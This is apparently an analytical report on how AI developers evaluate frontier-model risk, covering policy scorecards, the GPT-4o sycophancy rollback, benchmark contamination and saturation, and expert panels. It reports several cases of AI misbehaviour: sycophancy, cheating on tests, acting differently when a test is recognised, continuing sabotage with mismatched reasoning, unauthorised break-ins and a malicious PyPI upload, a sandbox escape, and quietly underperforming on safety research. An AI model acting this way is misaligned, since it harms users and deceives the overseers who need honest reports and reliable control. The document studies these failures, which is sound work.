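Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between that score and the median was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

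| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The developers scored especially badly on internal challenge. Eight of the twelve, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero on whether they had a senior executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on whether they involved internal auditors, who could check whether a safety team had followed its own procedures.

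The gap in governance is the most persuasive of these results because it doesn't depend on any unsolved scientific problem. Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of an engineered pandemic, but banks have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Appointing risk officers guarantees little, however, since Fraser Bank had them and they had little influence on strategy.

The totals deserve more caution than the individual findings. Each total combines 65 judgements into one percentage, and weighting them differently could change the ranking. The criteria come largely from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring. Policies score higher if they pair a measurable level of risk with a measurable level of protection in advance. Anthropic moved away from that approach two months later, so its 34% applies to an older policy. The new policy would probably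 lose marks for stating less in advance and might gain some for its Risk Reports.

Scoring companies only on what they promise in writing also means that a company can raise its score by making a promise and then breaking it. California's law on frontier AI partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish such policies and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that fears fines has a reason to promise less.

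### What companies did beyond or short of their policies

In known cases, developers have done both more and less than their written rules require. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners although its policy did not require this, and OpenAI slowed Astra before making a formal finding. Anthropic says that in 2024 it did slightly less than its rules required. Most of these examples come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicise extra caution than missed steps.

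Developers sometimes change a risk rating without a test reaching a set score. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company cited recent security incidents. If the rating had depended on a test reaching a fixed score, it might not have changed.

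A policy can also stay the same while the people who apply it change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the decision on Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Either way, the published framework was the same before and after July.

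## What goes wrong when scores carry the decision?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes a warning that the company overruled.

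### The update that users liked

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

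Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no real users. The results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

Meanwhile, in-house specialists had spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

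OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a vague objection. It launched because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and wrote that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

The A/B tests were also less independent evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI judged them with the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used to help train the update. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial because of that flaw. A short trial also couldn't show how people would feel after weeks of flattery, and OpenAI admitted in its first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

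The testers' concern may have been weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If they found something odd in every version, one more complaint told OpenAI little. But delaying a personality change by a few days would have done little harm, and someone could have used the time to ask the testers for examples and build a test from them. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern but no number to support it. OpenAI, unlike NASA, could reverse its decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and restored the old version over about 24 hours, starting on the Monday.

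### What OpenAI changed

Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to block releases. After the rollback, it promised to treat these problems, along with unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good.

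OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It planned to let some volunteers try updates early, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not say how strong testers' doubts must be to stop a launch, so testers with doubts would still have to persuade the people making the decision.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

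Every score is a proxy for something harder to measure. In April 2025, users' approval was a proxy for how good the model was for them. Dangerous-capability tests have the same weakness, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a clear example.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. An automatic grader checks designs for each of ten pathogens against five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires a model to do this for all ten, so the result looks reassuring.

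But Anthropic thinks the grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. Because the errors may run in both directions, the score gives no usable upper or lower limit, and Anthropic intends to drop the test.

Models can also pass a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, once accidentally set a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve. According to AISI, the model being tested kept trying to cheat. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but if it had succeeded, an automatic grader could have recorded a pass on an impossible task.

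### Tests that no longer separate models

On the virology image test, Anthropic counts any score that matches the human experts' average as notable, and recent models score more than twice that average. Anthropic also updated the software that runs the test, and has scores for two of the models from both versions:

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
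| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old software but lower under the new, though neither model had changed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. The test could still reveal a large jump, since the maximum score is 1, but its warning level is no longer useful because every new model exceeds it.

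Saturation is a bigger problem when a score suggests that a model may be dangerous. In another test, a model runs an influence campaign against simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were not human.

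That reading is defensible, but an inconclusive result doesn't rule out the danger either. If Anthropic had announced before the test that it would not count a high score, it could have avoided any suspicion that it chose that reading for convenience.

### Too little time and computing power

Mythos 5.1's results on an RNA design task may be too low because of weak elicitation. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplies RNA sequences and a score for each, but doesn't say what the score measures. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic treats success as an early sign of the skill needed to design new biological sequences, including dangerous ones.

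Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people, all from the top end of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours to run its tools, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Outside reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, which only partly overlaps the reviewers' range. The estimate is rough, and money is a crude way to compare a person with a program.

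Anthropic set two benchmarks, one for beating three-quarters of the people who did the task on average and one for beating the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both parts of the task, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the top human score. A model this close to the higher benchmark might pass it with a larger budget.

Anthropic's own results suggest that the model had more ability than the test brought out. In a separate run, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. Because all three conditions changed at once, the run can't show which of them made the difference. Anthropic did not compare these results with people's because the people had no such reports to learn from.

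The reviewers recommended a larger computing budget, or a published account of how the score changes as the budget grows. Such an account would be especially useful. If the score levels off, the testers have probably found the most that extra computing power can add. If it is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. That finding depended more on expert panels than on this task.

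Refusals can also lower a score. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse some of the biology tasks, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without the safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and developers used it widely to compare models. By February 2026 OpenAI had abandoned it, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

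The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. To check whether they had, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the problem's exact wording for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a function, and so rejected working fixes.

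That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was already close to the highest score a model could earn honestly.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. Remembered answers could therefore account for the rise, though nobody has shown that they did.

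Faulty tests make a model look less able than it is, while leaked answers make it look more able. The first error is more dangerous when a team is trying to rule out an ability, and the second could lead to unnecessary safeguards. But in a test of good behaviour, a leak is falsely reassuring, because the model may have learned the approved answers to those particular questions.

### Models that recognise a test

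A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test using a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that amounts to cheating. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

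| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. The work took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single, rather obvious honeypot, so peralice calls the result very tentative. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, a third of the rate of the next most honest model, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a weakness. Low cheating rates on honeypots may therefore be weak evidence of how models behave in everyday work.

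In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents on long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Testers therefore can't treat every score as a best case, as they could if suspecting a test always made models look better than they are.

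Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling them the test's true purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose.

This may also help explain the honeypot result, since peralice's line both mentioned a test and hinted at what it measured. If the effect depends on what a model believes about each test, no single adjustment will correct the scores. A team would have to compare tests with real use repeatedly, as OpenAI has started to do, and it can only do that for models people already use.

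More than one developer has this problem. OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning increased while it trained o3 and later models to be more capable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

### What 300 clean results can show

Even a well-made test supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from a clean result. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

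p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that. If people use the model a million times, a rate of 1% means 10,000 failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
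|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

A team worried about a failure rate of one in a million would need about three million trials without a failure. That much testing is seldom practical for the rarest and worst harms, particularly when each trial is a long task that a person has to check.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a real example close to the 300 trials above. In its 297 scenarios, a model works as a research agent inside an AI company, and some of the research would threaten the model's own continued operation. Testers looked for sabotage in Claude Mythos Preview and three other Claude models and found no case where a model started it on its own.

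If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound is again about 1%. But the scenarios were variations on a few features, such as the purpose and method of the research, so a model might treat many of them alike. If the 297 scenarios were equivalent to only 30 independent trials, the bound would be 9.5%. The 1% bound also depends on the graders, which were language models backed by human review, noticing every case. If they caught only half, the bound would be about 2%.

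In another condition, the institute gave each model a record of earlier work in which sabotage had already begun, and watched what the model did next. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 0%. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

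The 1% upper bound covers only conditions like those tested, so a 7% rate under other conditions doesn't contradict it. UK AISI considers results from the second condition less direct evidence because that condition may never occur in practice. It could still arise if one model takes over a task another has started.

The most serious doubt is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and more trials would not remove that doubt. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's tendency to notice the difference without being asked, and a model may have the ability without using it. But if recognising a test does explain a model's good behaviour, 30,000 clean results will show only how it behaves in tests.

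### The case for scores

Nearly all the evidence against these scores comes from other measurements. OpenAI found the leaked answers by testing for them, peralice compared cheating rates, and Hsu and Arnesen compared success rates in tests with those in real use. Researchers can often find and measure a flaw in a score like this. They have no similar way to judge, after the fact, the reliability of the GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was off.

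People who don't work for the developer can also check scores. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, on 484 of the 500 problems, and labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In June 2026 UK AISI announced that it was releasing parts of its evaluation software. Outsiders who have the same tasks and tools can repeat a result, or show that it depends on a choice the developer made.

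The drawback of this openness is that public tasks leak into training data. Dyno has never published its RNA sequences, so Anthropic can be confident that no model has been trained on them, but outsiders can't easily check the results. OpenAI suggests protecting published tests with passwords and adding marker text that lets developers filter them out of training data, though both measures rely on developers to cooperate.

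Test scores also make models easier to compare. The change between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 was visible because testers gave both models the same task with the same added line. A tester who had chatted with one model in September and the other in November might have noticed that the newer one seemed more honest but missed the reason.

The strongest argument for scores is that they can make it harder for a company to give in to commercial pressure. A company that wants to release a product can easily set aside an uneasy feeling, but to get past a limit it wrote down beforehand, somebody has to change the limit or openly override it.

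Having numbers doesn't by itself protect a decision from pressure. JPMorgan's investment office set aside its most alarming figure, and the scores for GPT-4o favoured the launch. A limit helps only if it covers the harm in question and the company has agreed in advance what will happen when a model exceeds it. OpenAI could have set such a limit for sycophancy in April 2025, since its staff already knew about the risk, but nobody had made sycophancy part of the launch decision.

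## What goes wrong when red-team findings and expert judgement carry it?

In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although several test scores were concerning. The model roughly matched top human performers on the RNA design task. In another test, it was better than a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. But specialists who had worked with Mythos 5.1 thought it could not replace a rare expert, and the decision depended mainly on their view.

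### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

Experts in weapons defence, virology and biosecurity each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model, then rated its help from 0 to 4. Nobody gave it a 4, which stands for insight that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, but a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

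Anthropic listed the weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas, and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. It also reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, so users who knew too little to object carried its mistakes forward. This is a good argument, because a team using the model would still need an expert to catch its errors.

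In a planning exercise, Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered rice fungus. Each team paired someone skilled in using language models with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on three. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

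The exercise matches the threshold's wording more closely than the ratings do, because it tests whether a model can substitute for specialist knowledge. Frontier Design Group concluded that in this scenario the model largely could, and Anthropic agreed. The finding therefore depends on how large the gap is between an ordinary specialist and one of the best in the world, which five teams planning a crop defence can't establish.

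The outside reviewers who had questioned the RNA task's budget accepted the finding, but they objected that it relied on possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons, and that no third party had assessed it. The system card supports the count of three chemists but does not give the size of the biology panel. Outsiders helped produce the evidence as panel members, organisers and graders, but METR's published assessment covers only AI research, and the card contains no outside organisation's verdict on the weapons finding.

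Anthropic limited the harm a mistake could do by applying the same stricter biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. A wrong finding would matter most if someone stole the model, or if a vetted organisation that uses it with looser safeguards misused it.

### How often safety experts agree

Disagreement like the chemists' may be normal. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The study then measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the scores of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would match about half the time.

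| Preferences counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs: strong confidence, after discussion, and a gap of at least two points | 77% |

The 77% therefore applies to cases in which one researcher was sure and saw a large difference. It comes from 85 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 9 percentage points either way, and probably more because the same proposals recur in several pairs. Discussion by itself did not improve agreement, and it seems to have helped only the people who felt sure afterwards.

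Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers had no skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability a. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to judges who are right about 62% of the time, and 77% to judges who are right about 87% of the time. But judges who share a bias will agree more often without being right more often. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten researchers from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and warn that this group may not be representative.

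Judging by the recorded discussions, a team could remove some of the disagreement by giving researchers more time. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading won't settle two other kinds of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

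Rating a research proposal differs from rating a weapons risk, but in both cases there are no known correct answers to check the ratings against. Teams can't yet rely on a model to do the rating either, since the best one tested matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

### Few experts with the same blind spot

One person can change the result of a small panel. The chemists' ratings of 3, 3 and 0 average 2, but without the third chemist the average would be 3.

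Small panels can also make a rule much stricter than intended. Anthropic's April rule for novel weapons required at least three experts to give a 4, so a panel of three chemists would have to be unanimous. If half of all qualified chemists would give a 4, a panel of three would meet the rule 12.5% of the time, while a panel of nine would meet it 91% of the time. Anthropic doesn't state a numerical rule for the September panels, so readers can't tell what ratings would have changed the finding.

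Adding people helps less when their errors are related. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, then n experts are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine experts and a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 2.6.

The experts who rated Mythos 5.1 shared at least one source of error. They generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. If so, the ratings were all too low for the same reason, and adding more experts would not have corrected them. Anthropic acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence.

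### Vivid cases

A memorable episode can be given too much weight, even when it is reassuring. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. One of them, an internal research model, eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped. Someone who read only that transcript might conclude that the model behaves well once it understands the situation.

Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the same transcript to see what else it might have done. In most reruns it kept attacking, so its stopping in the original transcript may have been luck.

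Collections of failures have a related weakness, because they can show how a model fails but not how often, unless someone also counts the tasks it did well. Anthropic, for example, gathered cases from daily work in which Mythos 5.1 fell short of a skilled person, to judge whether the model could replace the company's researchers.

### Deadlines and tired readers

The researchers in the TASTE study had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, which may help explain the misreadings. Fatigue is also a plausible problem, but there is little direct evidence of it here. Nobody measured whether these researchers were tired, and Anthropic doesn't report how long its red-teamers worked at a stretch.

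On 30 July, Anthropic described three of the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The organisers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted these statements as sincere.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now thought the models had been reckless and had read evidence in ways that let them continue. It admitted it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements, and explained it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

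In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. When investigators reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Running these experiments took longer than reading the transcript but changed the conclusion.

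Time for review is also short before a company gives a new model to its own staff. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's review at that stage is much briefer than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible.

### Dependence on the employer

Some of the people who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks worked for Anthropic, including a group of its science fellows, and the company chose the outside experts. There is no published evidence that any of them softened a rating. But a company can still influence a judgement by choosing whom to consult, what to ask and which doubts to treat as decisive.

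In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the argument with access to some confidential material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. This is a firmer reason for concern than suspicion about motives. For the August Risk Report, thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not done so.

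### Reasoning that outsiders cannot repeat

Outsiders can't rerun a weapons panel as they can a benchmark. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the conversations, which contain plans for mass harm. Readers therefore see only a median, a short list of weaknesses and the company's explanation of how they fit together.

Outside evaluators can have the same problem. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities partly on a source that it could not disclose. Companies can share more of their evidence when secrecy matters less. Anthropic published the full transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could check and extend its analysis, and readers can now judge how much the model seemed to know.

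### Standards that drift between models

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model before Mythos 5.1, it also found that the model fell short of the higher weapons threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds very close to what the April version of the threshold described.

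Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5 and showed no significant improvement on the weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model. An unclear judgement about Mythos 5 had become the standard for judging Mythos 5.1. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in the same way. Many modest gains can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals.

Anthropic also changed the threshold between April and September, focusing it on replacing scarce experts. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon, such as a model making an existing expert much faster. The revision may well have made the threshold clearer, but it came after several models had met the old threshold as literally worded.

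### The August change in the misalignment rating

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in words. In February 2026, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, with Mythos Preview, it changed the rating to "very low, but higher than for previous models". In July, it rated the risk "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic then disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 4 August UK AISI reported another, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Ten days later, as Axios reported, Anthropic raised its rating to "low".

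Anthropic attributed the change in its risk rating to uncertainty and maintained that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Learning that you are worse at noticing problems than you thought should raise your estimate of risk. It is also new evidence, although the article concludes that the rating changed because of uncertainty rather than new evidence.

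Suppose a company gives its model a 5% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and believes it would notice such a fault 90% of the time. After months without any sign of one, the chance falls to:

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005

If the company then learns that it would notice only half the time, the same clean record supports a weaker conclusion:

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026

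The risk is about five times as high, although nobody has seen the fault itself.

The numbers are invented, but Anthropic had reason to lower its estimate of what it would notice. Its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. It found the first three incidents only by searching old transcripts, and it did not discover a fourth, from January, until August. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and these would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled them. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

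Raising the rating was therefore sound. Anthropic could have raised it without the incidents, because it had already rated one component of the risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". As thezvi pointed out, the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one component.

Nobody can check whether "low" was high enough, because "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. thezvi leaned towards "medium". Under the September reading, the incidents were also stronger evidence of misalignment than Anthropic had assumed in August. However, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, and it does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment.

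Incidents are a poor guide to how often a model will act harmfully. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the three incidents it found came from six test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But in a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Most of the transcripts probably contained no similar opportunity for harm. A risk rating based on the search would be much lower than one based on the simulation, and neither measures how often such situations will arise in real use.

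### Why teams still need expert judgement

People can notice a danger before anyone has thought of a test for it, as the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o did. In another case, Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but held back from inventing new ones, and did not make this clear. Staff found out three days later, when somebody read through the notebook, according to thezvi. The refusal may have been reasonable, but a developer needs to know when a model quietly does less than asked on safety research.

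A single finding can also be enough to prove that a flaw exists. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

The finding on Mythos 5.1 is that a danger is absent, which is harder to establish than its presence, but it rests on more than a failure to find anything. The experts recorded mistakes that prove the model makes such errors, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that turned out to be guesses.

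It is harder to conclude from these errors that the model can't replace an expert, because better prompts or software might remove them. Anthropic found that these changes removed some errors, but a shortage of new ideas and gaps in knowledge remained despite persistent effort. How reassuring this is depends on who tried to fix these problems and for how long.

Expert judgement can also lead to new tests. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. After people reviewed the transcripts, Anthropic added a misconfigured exercise of this kind to its pre-release checks.

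## What did Anthropic do when its tests stopped giving an answer?

Anthropic's risk reports also cover the danger that AI could take over research and development. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic worried that a country using AI to get far ahead in a key technology could upset the balance of power, and that models with dangerous goals could do far more harm if they ran the research. AI that improved AI could also make every other risk arrive sooner. Anthropic guessed this was the threat most likely to transform the world, though it had no agreed estimate of how likely that was.

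Anthropic judged this risk several times during 2026. Its tests had mostly stopped being informative, so it relied first on a survey of colleagues, then on measures of how fast its models were improving, and finally on a forecast.

### Sixteen colleagues

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer at the company. A model that couldn't do that job was a long way from automating all of the company's research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields because it understood AI research best.

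The tests gave Anthropic little useful evidence. In one internal suite, a model has to improve machine-learning code and train small models, and Opus 4.6 was at or near the top score on most of the tasks. Another suite was based on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. A score below 0.6, a threshold the suite's designer chose by judgement, would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

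Because the model scored above 0.6, Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out the capability it tested for. The model solved fewer than half of a hard set of 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified the same month. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

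The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It asked them whether the model, given three months' work on the tools around it, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it would. They said the model couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

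Anthropic turned to people who had used the model, as Mikes's sceptics would have done. But it then counted their answers and used the count in place of the missing test score. The staff's description of what the model couldn't do was probably more useful than the count, because anyone could later check whether a new model still had the same weaknesses.

### What was wrong with the survey

METR reviewed this part of the report that spring, with access to the survey questions and other private material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds problems with the form, the follow-up and the way Anthropic used the result.

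The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, which is not very low, the result would have been the same.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had a lower opinion of the model on reflection. Such conversations can correct misunderstandings, but Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had misread the question in a way that implied less risk kept their answer. METR read summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. It still thought employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than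 on a form.

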